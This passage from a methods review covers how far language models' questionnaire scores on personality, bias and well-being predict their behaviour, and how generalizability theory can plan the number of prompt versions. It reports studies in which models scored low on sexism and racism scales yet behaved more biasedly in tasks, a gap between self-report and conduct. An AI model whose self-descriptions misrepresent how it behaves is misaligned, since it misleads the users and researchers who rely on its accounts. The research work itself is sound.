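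This reading cannot explain the five models that gave the same number throughout, or the lottery tasks, whose options describe no feelings. It could explain part of the bias on personality scales, and researchers could test this by having models answer the same items again as a typical human. *The Shared Latent Structure* included such a condition, and items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy were among those where disagreement between models fell most. If b also shrinks under that instruction, some of the apparent response bias is reluctance, or willingness, to claim human experience.

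## Checking questionnaire scores against other evidence

A score can stay the same through every change of wording, order and labels and still measure the wrong thing. A model's extraversion score, for example, might reflect how its developers trained it to describe itself and have little to do with how it writes. Checking this takes evidence from outside the questionnaire, and psychologists distinguish three kinds:

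- Convergent validity: the score correlates with other measures of the same construct, such as a second extraversion questionnaire.
- Discriminant validity: the score correlates less with measures of different constructs, such as neuroticism.
- Criterion validity: the score predicts something that the construct should affect, such as how sociable a person's messages are.

Criterion validity matters most to anyone who wants to know how a model will behave, since two questionnaires may agree only because they share a format.

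### Scores and text under assigned personas

The most favourable evidence comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues posted in 2023 and published in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families. Each prompt contained one of 50 short biographies, with lines such as "My favorite holiday is Halloween". Combining each biography with every one of five instructions and five sets of answer options gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent answered 419 items: 300 from the IPIP-NEO, 44 from the Big Five Inventory, and 75 from tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity.

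The table shows the correlation between the two personality questionnaires' scores for the same trait, and how far it exceeded the average correlation between different traits. The researchers required this difference to be at least 0.40.

| Model | Correlation for the same trait | Margin over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
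| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Convergent validity was high in most of the instruction-tuned models and absent in the base models. Discriminant validity was weaker, and only five of the 18 models reached the required margin. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores on different traits correlated at about 0.56, so a large part of the agreement between questionnaires was not specific to any trait.

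These correlations compare 1,250 versions of one model, so they don't show whether the questionnaires can tell one model from another. Each simulated respondent also had the same biography, instruction and answer options in both questionnaires. If one set of options made the model more likely to agree with items, it could shift both scores together wherever forward- and reverse-keyed items were unbalanced, and the prompt artifact would then be mistaken for convergent validity.

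The scores also correlated with the other tests much as they do in people. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement. But those tests were questionnaires too, so Serapio-García and colleagues added a comparison with generated text. Their prompts set a trait to one of nine levels by combining adjectives such as "talkative" with qualifiers such as "extremely". Four models completed the IPIP-NEO and wrote social media updates under the same 2,250 prompts. Software designed to infer personality from text then rated the updates. Its ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

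The same prompt produced both the score and the text, so the two can correlate even if nothing else connects them. For example, if the prompted level correlates 0.9 with the score and 0.75 with the text, the score and text will correlate at about 0.68 (0.9 × 0.75) through the prompt alone. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the prompts pushed traits to both extremes and a wider spread raises correlations. This part of the experiment also used only one instruction and one set of answer options.

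The result is good evidence that a questionnaire can confirm whether a persona has taken effect. For models that haven't been given a persona, findings on whether a higher extraversion score goes with more sociable writing have been much less encouraging.

### Default scores and behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) treated each of 17 models as one respondent, without a persona. They paired three questionnaires with tasks that ordinary users might give a model.

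| Questionnaire | Task | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for men and women | Use of gender-stereotyped words |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users | Better-off areas recommended to white users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on everyday dilemmas | Advice that upholds the moral value at stake |

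The researchers first tested reliability. Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed those of 150 American participants. Changing "Your answer:" to "Your answer?" left at least three quarters of the answers the same in most models. Reversing the options changed far more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism one.

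The questionnaires nevertheless correlated with one another as theory predicts. Sexism correlated 0.47 with racism, respect for authority correlated 0.43 with benevolent sexism (the view of women as pure and in need of protection), and concern for fairness correlated −0.37 with hostile sexism. These figures are imprecise because there were 17 models, and a 95% interval around 0.47 runs from roughly 0 to 0.77.

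The models' behaviour in the tasks did not match their questionnaire scores. The correlations between scores and behaviour were negative or weakly positive for morality and negative for sexism and racism, so the models with the lowest sexism and racism scores tended to show the most bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled letters for women with words like "warm" and "generous". Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on racism but make more unequal housing recommendations.

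Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. That would explain why biased models get low scores. The housing result may also arise because larger models know more about the neighbourhoods of American cities and so have more information they can use to discriminate. Testing each construct with only one task cannot show which explanation is correct.

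A mismatch could also arise because sexism and racism scales describe human attitudes. Contreras tested this possibility with the questionnaire written for models, which has five factors describing tendencies such as guardedness and verbosity. Each of the 25 models answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times, giving 2,500 replies. Three language models rated every reply, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

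Human raters and the judge models agreed reasonably well about how the tested models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The questionnaire scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings lowers these correlations, so even a perfect questionnaire could reach only the square root of the ratings' reliability. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.62, which allows a correlation of almost 0.8, but the actual correlation was −0.14.

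Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of 0.40. That is about 70% of the maximum possible given the ratings (0.56), although the interval (−0.18 to 0.70) includes zero. Even so, verbosity scores hardly predicted how many words the models wrote (0.12).

Scores for responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with the user, correlated 0.53 with language-model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Using only the model judges would therefore have made this factor look more valid. The difference between the correlations is barely significant and may be chance, but it is a reason to include human raters.

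### Response probabilities and recognisable items

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* uses the probabilities of replies instead of ratings of free text. The researchers used 104 real user queries, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had completed personality and value questionnaires and judged how closely each reply matched their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable, for example, if agreeable people identified with it. The researchers then calculated each reply's probability under eight open-weight models and ranked the traits and values by the average log-probability of the replies associated with them.

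Long and short versions of the same questionnaire ranked a model's values and traits similarly, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77. Questionnaire rankings correlated with rankings from reply probabilities at only 0.11 to 0.31. Option order is unlikely to explain this weak correlation, because the researchers averaged the questionnaire scores over both directions of the scale.

They also checked whether the replies were a fair test. Among people held out from the tagging, those with a given questionnaire profile identified more with the matching replies. This control is important because it shows that the questionnaires and the replies have something in common when people are the respondents.

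Another weakness is that the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long replies are less probable regardless of the advice they contain. If each token has an average log-probability of −1, a 60-token reply scores −60 and a 40-token reply scores −40, a gap that could easily hide a preference for one value over another. The low agreement persisted when the researchers corrected for length, but style and vocabulary also affect probability.

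The same paper suggests that the questionnaire results may be orderly because models recognise the trait each item measures. On the Big Five Inventory, the trait an item belonged to accounted for 49% of the variance in a model's item scores. The researchers rewrote the items to make the traits harder to recognise, changing "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share then fell to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. On the 40-item values questionnaire it fell only from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance.

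The models may therefore answer consistently partly because they recognise what an item is about. But the rewritten item is a stronger claim than the original. Many talkative people stop talking when everyone else does, so some of the consistency may have been lost because the rewritten items no longer measure quite the same thing.

### How far personas reach into behaviour

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* also complicates the favourable results on personas. The researchers gave seven models demographic personas, such as a person over 80 or a left-wing voter, and compared the resulting shifts in ten values with human differences in the European Social Survey. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of shifts point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. It averaged 0.60 for the longer values questionnaire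 and −0.03 for the reply probabilities. The questionnaire shifts were more than three times as large as the human differences, relative to the spread of values in a profile.

Serapio-García and colleagues' prompts named the trait and let the model write anything that fitted it. In the other experiment, the persona "over 80" only suggested a set of values, and the five candidate replies were fixed in advance. Either difference could explain why personas carried over to behaviour in one experiment and not in the other.

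In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) used personas that specified trait levels, as Serapio-García and colleagues had, but measured decisions. In each of 11 tasks, the model made a small choice, such as how many points to allocate, by giving a number from 0 to 99 and then a short explanation. GPT-5.4 converted the response into a trait score from 1 to 5, which the researchers then adjusted to the distribution of human scores. When 14 models played people with high or low levels of a trait, 12 came closer to the target on the questionnaire than in their decisions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average error was 0.12 points on the questionnaire and 0.55 in its decisions. DeepSeek-V3's errors were almost the same, at 0.655 and 0.659.

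Yang and colleagues tested 14 models without personas and measured the mean squared difference between questionnaire and decision scores across the five traits. This difference was 0.445 for people and higher for 11 of the models. Much of the difference came from neuroticism. GLM-5 scored 1.08 for neuroticism on the questionnaire, close to the minimum, and 3.39 on the decision tasks, which accounts for about 60% of its total difference.

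A model that always scored 3 on both tests, regardless of their content, would have a gap of zero, so a small gap is not necessarily a good sign. Qwen3-1.7B had the smallest gap, at 0.189, because its questionnaire scores all lay between 3.00 and 3.17 and its decisions were mostly near the midpoint as well.

The tasks are also imperfect measures of personality in people. The researchers kept a task only if participants' decisions correlated with their questionnaire scores, and after three rounds of revision those correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.54. Selecting tasks this way tends to exaggerate the correlations, so a new sample would probably give lower ones.

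### A well-being scale under five changes of prompt

Most of these experiments can compare the score with some measure of behaviour. A comparable measure for well-being is hard to identify, so researchers may be tempted to rely on consistency instead. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, looked for ways to measure whatever welfare language models might have. One of their instruments was the Ryff scale, a 42-item questionnaire covering six aspects of well-being, including autonomy and purpose in life.

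They adapted items that presuppose a human life and put each one to the model in a fresh conversation. Answers run from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). After recoding, totals range from 42 to 294, and higher totals mean greater well-being. Four models completed the scale about 20 times with the basic prompt and about 20 times with each of five additions:

- Code: return the response as a string in a code block.
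- Symbols: end every sentence with a random mathematical symbol.
- Flowers: add a flower emoji after every word.
- Dialogue: first judge whether a conversation between two anxious friends is fit for a newspaper.
- Cats: assume a dislike of cats.

The table shows the mean totals. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused too many items in the flower condition to receive a score.

| Model | Basic | Code | Symbols | Flowers | Dialogue | Cats |
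|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 178 | 204 | 194 | 199 | 199 | 195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170 | 191 | 172 | 175 | 202 | 198 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210 | 213 | 194 | – | 253 | 236 |
| Hermes 3 70B | 161 | 165 | 173 | 183 | 167 | 155 |

Asking for a code block raised Opus 4's total by 26 points, or 0.6 points per item, although the request has no bearing on well-being. The additions also changed how the models compare. Sonnet 3.7 scored 32 points above Opus 4 with the basic prompt, but the two were level with the addition of mathematical symbols. The largest shift, 43 points for Sonnet 3.7 after the dialogue, is less clearly a prompt artifact, because a conversation about pretending to cope might reasonably affect later answers.

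Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the scale does not track one stable state of welfare. But they were struck by how consistent the answers were within each version of the prompt, and suggest that this consistency may require a stable internal reference point. They counted a run as consistent if the answers had a standard deviation below 2 on at least four of the six subscales, and nearly all runs met this criterion.

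The rule is easy to pass without any such reference point. A model that answers 4, "neither agree nor disagree", to every item has a standard deviation of 0 and a total of 42 × 4 = 168. A model that answers 3, "a little agree", to every item contradicts itself throughout, since half the items are reverse-keyed. Recoding turns its answers into 3s and 5s, which have a standard deviation of at most about 1.1 and the same total of 168. With the basic prompt, three of the four models had totals within 10 points of 168.

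The totals were stable from run to run, but this is also weak evidence, because random differences between answers largely cancel in a sum. Opus 4's basic total had a standard deviation of 4.8, which is what 42 independently varying answers would produce if each had a standard deviation of 0.74.

Totals far from 168 are more informative. Sonnet 3.7 scored 253 after the dialogue, an average of 6 out of 7 per item after recoding. A model that gave every item the same answer could not reach that average. Sonnet 3.7 must have agreed with most of the favourable statements and rejected most of the unfavourable ones, so it was responding to their content. But with mathematical symbols its average was 4.6. Consistency within one prompt shows that the model can tell which answers go together, but not which of the two profiles, if either, belongs to the model.

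Opus 4's total score rose with every addition, which Tagliabue and Dung found curious. This may be because any extra task makes the model give fewer neutral answers. Counting the neutral answers (4s) in each condition would test this.

Their other experiment included a behavioural criterion, which the Ryff scale lacked. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to discuss, then let them explore four virtual rooms of letters, one of them devoted to those topics. Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters on its stated interests and about two on each of the other themes. For Sonnet 3.7, the preferred topics made up 26% of the letters it read, almost exactly the share expected by chance. Stated interests therefore predicted Opus 4's behaviour but not Sonnet 3.7's, a difference that could not have been found by checking only whether the stated interests were consistent.

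### Why scores and behaviour disagree

A prompt artifact is the simplest explanation for a gap between a model's questionnaire scores and other evidence. If reversing the options changes most of a model's answers, its score from a single order is unlikely to predict anything. Comparisons between models have a similar problem, because response bias accounts for most of the differences between them on at least one long Big Five questionnaire. These problems probably explain part of why the scores failed to match other evidence in the smaller models that Jung and colleagues tested.

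Scale direction cannot fully explain the gap, because the comparison of questionnaire scores with reply probabilities found little agreement even after averaging over both directions. Question format may also matter. When Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of rating scales, the two methods ranked the models in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07). None of these comparisons with behaviour tested every combination of questionnaire wording, labels and order, so nobody yet knows how much of the gap would remain under such a design.

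This evidence somewhat weakens the idea that human constructs do not fit models. If terms borrowed from human psychology were the main problem, a questionnaire about refusals and disclaimers should have done much better than one about sexism, and it did not. However, Contreras derived the five factors from how models answered the items, so they may be dimensions of self-description. Factors derived from the models' replies, rather than from their questionnaire answers, might be different.

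Poor measures of behaviour certainly contribute to the weak correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour. A single task, such as writing reference letters, has the same weakness as a questionnaire with a single item, and reply probabilities depend on many things besides values. This explanation is least convincing for guardedness, because people agreed with one another and with the judge models about which models were cautious, yet the questionnaire did not predict those ratings. We shouldn't expect a correlation near 1, though, since people's questionnaire scores correlate at only about 0.4 with the personality that software infers from their writing.

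Questionnaire items can also be more general than the behaviour they are compared with. In the moral dilemmas discussed earlier, models' free-text decisions agreed closely with their ratings of the same dilemmas. But a statement such as "I tend to decline ambiguous requests" covers thousands of situations, and 20 prompts sample very few of them. To tell whether a mismatch comes from this difference or from a real gap between self-report and behaviour, researchers could ask models to predict what they would do with particular requests, then send those requests in fresh conversations.

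## How many prompt versions are enough

Adding items, prompt versions or repeated runs makes a mean score more precise, but not equally. Huang and colleagues ran 2,500 versions of a questionnaire once each, whereas Contreras gave every item to every model 30 times. The better way to use a limited number of runs depends on how much answers vary between versions compared with between items and between repeats. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a method for measuring these amounts and planning a study around them.

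The researcher first runs a small crossed pilot, called a generalizability study, to estimate how much variance comes from each source. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict the error of other designs without running them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, recommends doing both before choosing a design.

### Estimating the variance from each source

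Suppose a pilot gives one model 30 items in six prompt versions and repeats each combination three times, which takes 540 calls. A version here is a full set of the features that apply to every item, such as the instruction and the option labels. Each answer is the sum of an overall mean, an item effect, a version effect, the interaction between the two, and the noise of the single run. The variance of each effect is called a variance component.

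The researcher can calculate the components from mean squares, the standard output of an analysis of variance. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 3.82 | (3.82 − 0.22) / 18 | 0.20 |
| Versions | 4.72 | (4.72 − 0.22) / 90 | 0.05 |
| Items × versions | 0.22 | (0.22 − 0.10) / 3 | 0.04 |
| Repeats | 0.10 | | 0.10 |

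The mean square for versions is the variance of the six version means, multiplied by the 90 answers behind each mean. Interaction and noise would make the six means differ a little even if the versions had no effect of their own. The mean square of 0.22 in the third row measures this contribution, so the researcher subtracts it from the mean square for versions and divides the result by 90. The other rows work in the same way.

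With N items, V versions and R runs of each combination, the variance of the mean score is

Var(mean) = σ²_items / N + σ²_versions / V + σ²_items×versions / (N × V) + σ²_repeats / (N × V × R)

and the standard error is its square root. For a 44-item scale and a budget of 440 calls, one version run ten times gives

0.20/44 + 0.05/1 + 0.04/44 + 0.10/440 = 0.0557, a standard error of 0.24

while ten versions run once give

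0.20/44 + 0.05/10 + 0.04/440 + 0.10/440 = 0.0099, a standard error of 0.10.

| Versions | Runs of each | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 44 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 10 | 440 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 2 | 440 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1 | 440 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1 | 880 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 1 | 2,200 | 0.07 |

Running a single version ten times instead of once barely lowers the standard error, because repeats reduce only the last term and the version term stays at 0.05. Beyond ten or twenty versions, the 44 items become the main limit, and the standard error would be 0.07 even with unlimited versions. A researcher who draws conclusions only about those 44 items can drop the first term. With 440 calls, the standard error is then 0.23 for one version run ten times and 0.07 for ten versions run once.

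The formula applies to features that affect all items at once. When each item has its own paraphrases, their effects partly cancel across items, so their variance is divided by N × V. If paraphrases had a variance of 0.09, using one for each of 44 items would add only 0.09/44 = 0.002 to the variance of the mean. Adding instructions and label sets therefore makes a scale score more precise than adding item paraphrases does. If option order has only two levels, the researcher can use each order in half of the versions instead of sampling at random.

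When two models are compared on the same prompt version, any effect that the version has equally on both scores cancels in the difference. Suppose the version variance is 0.05, of which 0.03 is common to all models and 0.02 is specific to each model. If both models receive the same single version, the choice of version adds a standard error of √(2 × 0.02) = 0.20 to the difference between their scores. If they receive different versions, the standard error is √(2 × 0.05) = 0.32. Every model should therefore get the same set of prompts.

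The main study may not need repeats, but the pilot needs them to distinguish an interaction from noise. As the Stanford chapter explains, one run per combination can't separate the two. If the main study will also use single runs, the distinction does not matter, because the formula then divides both components by N × V.

A pilot with few versions gives only a rough estimate of the version component. With the six versions above, a 95% interval around 0.05 runs from about 0.02 to 0.31 if version effects are normally distributed. The predicted standard error for ten versions could then be from 0.08 to 0.19. Ten versions run once each would still have a smaller standard error than one version run ten times, wherever the version component falls in its interval.

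### Confidence intervals that ignore the prompt

Researchers who use a single prompt usually calculate the standard error from the spread of the item scores. In the example with one version and ten runs, the item scores have a variance of 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.25, which gives a standard error of √(0.25/44) = 0.075. The actual standard error is 0.24, so an interval meant to contain the true mean 95% of the time would contain it about 47% of the time.

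Adding items makes this worse. With 440 items, the calculated standard error falls to 0.024, but the real one falls only to 0.22, because the error from using a single prompt version remains. The interval now contains the true mean only about 16% of the time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) demonstrates this pattern in simulations and then applies generalizability theory to several real tasks.

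One task was AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, with which Messing is affiliated. Three judge models decided whether 141 replies from other models were safe. Messing crossed the judges with five wordings of the judging instruction, three temperatures and eight repeats, which took 50,760 calls and cost about $12. Disagreement between judges about particular replies was the largest source of variance. The instruction's wording accounted for less than 5% of the total variance.

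The decision study estimated that using three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% compared with the usual practice of one judge, one wording and one run, at nine times the cost. The full factorial, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much as the usual practice but reduce the error by only a few per cent more.

Wording can still matter elsewhere. Messing's five wordings were a language model's paraphrases of one instruction, and Messing treats the resulting estimate as a lower bound. Schwager and colleagues varied instructions and option labels more widely, on personality items with no correct answer, and found large effects. A questionnaire has no judges unless a model classifies free-text answers, in which case the choice of classifier is another source of variance.

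Wording can also add more error to a mean score than its small share of the variance suggests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing attributed 43.4% of the variance in single answers to items and 0.5% to wording. With 200 items and one wording, the formula divides the first figure by 200 and the second by 1, giving 0.22 and 0.5, so wording contributes more than twice as much error variance to the mean score as items do. In Messing's simulated comparisons, spreading calls over several wordings kept reducing the error after all 200 items were in use, while repeating a single wording did not.

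Because the largest source of variation differs between tasks, each new use needs its own pilot. To find that source, Messing suggests at least 30 items, two versions and three runs, or about 180 calls. For usable estimates, Messing recommends three versions and five runs, or 450 calls with 30 items. Messing reports that the estimate of prompt sensitivity then has a bias below 4%, but that is an average over many pilots, and a single pilot with three versions can still be far off. Messing also finds that 95% intervals based on so few versions contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time, and recommends a bootstrap correction.

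### Which prompts count as interchangeable

Any estimate of prompt variance depends on which prompts the researcher would accept as versions of the same test. Kishore (2026) gives a rule for choosing them in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for researchers who use language models to rate learners' English. The researcher first fixes the rubric, meaning the criteria, the scale and the descriptions of its levels. The versions may differ only in features irrelevant to the construct, such as the order of the descriptions, the role given to the model or the output format, so a version that adds a criterion is a different instrument. Before collecting any data, the researcher has two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent.

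For a questionnaire, the rule would exclude the "safety filter" introduction in Debevc and colleagues' political test. It also guards against the opposite error of using near-identical paraphrases, which make a test look more stable than it is. For example, a researcher who changes only a comma in each version will find almost no prompt variance.

Kishore recommends six to ten vetted versions and uses simulated data to show why. In the simulation, three models rate 120 learners' requests five times under each of four prompts. With only four prompts, the estimate of the prompt component was imprecise, at 0.053 with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Repeated runs can also mislead. The five runs for any one prompt and model had a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once differences between prompts and models counted as error. Five runs of the same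 prompt and model raised it to 0.78, whereas four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances behind these figures, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence of how real models behave.

### Significance tests when prompts vary

Using several prompt versions creates a problem when researchers then apply an ordinary significance test. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had ten models from the Mistral and Qwen families play shoppers and say whether they would buy a product that a customer had mentioned. To measure how often a test gives a false positive, they split 50 wordings of a wish to buy sneakers in half and compared the halves as if they were different messages.

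The sign test counts how many personas prefer each message and checks whether the split is more uneven than coin tosses would produce. At the usual 5% level, it should find a false difference in 5% of trials. With 50 personas, five wordings per message and five repeats, it found one in 35% to 71% of trials for nine of the ten models. The tenth always answered "yes". Doubling the repeats did not lower the rate for any model. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, another standard choice, failed in a similar way.

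This happens because a wording tends to move many personas in the same direction. If the five wordings in one half happen to be more appealing, most of the 50 personas will lean towards that half, and the sign test will treat them as 50 independent observations. A test that treats simulated respondents as independent people has the same weakness whenever they all receive the same few instructions.

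Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that treats the wordings as the independent units:

1. Pair the wordings of the two messages and calculate the difference within each pair, averaged over all personas and repeats.
2. Take the mean of these differences.
3. Reverse the sign of each difference at random, recalculate the mean, and repeat this many times.
4. Report how often the recalculated mean is at least as far from zero as the original.

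On the sneaker data with the same numbers of personas, wordings and repeats, this test found a false difference in 2% to 7% of trials for the nine models.

The test needs at least six versions to reach the 5% level if the researcher counts every pattern of signs. Five versions give five differences, which have 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, and at least two of these, the observed pattern and its mirror image, are as extreme as the result. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625. With six versions, it is 2/64 ≈ 0.03. Helm and Priebe drew the patterns at random, so some of their p-values for five versions could fall below 0.05 by chance.

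More wordings also make real differences easier to detect. In a comparison of sneakers with boots, 50 personas received either five wordings 20 times each or 20 wordings five times each. With the same number of calls, using 20 wordings raised the share of trials in which the test found a difference from 16% to 67% for Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model and from 29% to 90% for Qwen3 32B. More wordings could not show which product shoppers prefer, because the Mistral model favoured sneakers and Qwen3 8B favoured boots.

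Some of the sneaker wordings would probably fail Kishore's rule. One asks for "running shoes", which not everyone who wants sneakers would buy. Part of the variation between wordings may therefore come from a difference in the product. The sign test is still flawed, because it would count variation from either source as a preference.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging across prompt versions removes biases that push answers in opposite directions, such as the preference for the first option that cancelled out when Brucks and Toubia combined their 32 prompts. It does not remove biases that all versions share, such as a tendency to agree when every item is forward-keyed.

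Suppose all the prompt versions share a bias that adds 0.3 points to the score. With ten versions and a standard error of 0.10, the 95% interval would usually miss the true value. Adding versions with the same bias would narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

The Stanford chapter notes that judge models can share a bias, such as favouring the first of two answers, so they can agree closely and still be biased. Kishore built such a bias into the simulation by having all the models give longer texts higher scores. The average of 12 ratings still met the usual standards for agreement with human raters, and only a separate check of scores against text length revealed the bias.

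Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found evidence of shared bias in real data. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons under several prompts, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with the pupils' learning gains. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the observers' ratings. Combining models often weakened the relationship with learning gains or made it more negative, even when the researchers kept only unanimous ratings. Weak correlations are unsurprising, because learning gains are a noisy measure and a transcript records only part of a year's teaching. But if the models' errors were independent, the ratings they agreed on should have matched learning gains better.

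### Reporting the spread

Readers need two numbers to judge the uncertainty from prompts. The standard error measures how precisely the study has estimated the average score over versions. The standard deviation across versions measures how far the score from one reasonable prompt may fall from that average. In the worked example, ten versions give a standard error of 0.10, but scores from single versions have a standard deviation of 0.23. Running 50 versions would reduce the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same.

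The spread of scores across prompt versions can matter more than the mean. A model that scores between 3.3 and 3.5 under every prompt and one that ranges from 2.4 to 4.4 may both average 3.4, but only the first has a score worth reporting without specifying the prompt. If the scores fall into two clusters, the mean may describe neither, so a plot of every version's mean is better than a standard deviation alone. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues took a similar approach to benchmarks in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimating how performance is distributed across many prompt variants instead of relying on one.

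### Software and disclosure

Researchers can produce the versions with a short script or dedicated software. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents a free Python package for giving questionnaires to language models, with an interface that requires no programming. The package can reverse or shuffle options and questions, change the labels, add or remove a middle option, and introduce synonyms, paraphrases or typing errors. It supports all three kinds of readout and handles every step from building the prompts to extracting the answers, but it does not yet support base models.

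QSTN also lets researchers ask each item in a new conversation, ask all the items in sequence in one conversation, or put them all in a single prompt. Kreutner and colleagues compared these modes by having ten models predict how 7,530 American survey respondents felt about 16 social groups. For Llama 3.3 70B, the single prompt took about 1.6 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for separate conversations and 9.5 hours for the sequence. The single prompt's predictions for subgroups were also about 8% closer to the real answers than those from separate conversations.

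Kreutner and colleagues recommend putting all the questions in a single prompt by default when a questionnaire uses long persona descriptions, provided that researchers first test this with their own model and task. That advice suits studies that predict human answers. It is riskier for studies that test the model's own traits, because GPT-4 gave more flattering answers when it saw 20 personality items at once.

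Someone who wants to repeat a study needs more than the name of the questionnaire and the model. This list adapts Kishore's reporting checklist to questionnaires:

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| All items and the scoring key | Reverse-keyed items determine how much response bias remains |
| The full text of every prompt version, and how the researchers checked equivalence | A changed meaning can look like a prompt artifact |
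| The combinations run, the number of repeats and the items per conversation | Missing cells can merge effects, and earlier items can change answers |
| The exact model identifier and the dates of access | A model can change while its name stays the same |
| Temperature, reasoning setting and reasoning tokens used | The same setting can produce very different amounts of reasoning |
| The readout, the rules for extracting answers and the rate of invalid answers in each cell | Different readouts can give different answers, and refusals may cluster in certain cells |
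| Variance components with intervals, and the mean for each version | Readers can judge the spread and plan their own designs |
| Raw outputs and code | Others can rescore the answers or correct a mistake |

The list of prompts should include versions that the researchers tried and abandoned. In the worked example, someone who ran ten versions and reported only the highest score would overstate the average by about 0.35 points. Messing simulated the same practice for ratings on a five-point scale and found that choosing the best of ten configurations would inflate the score by an expected 0.26 points. A reader who sees only the chosen prompt cannot detect this inflation.
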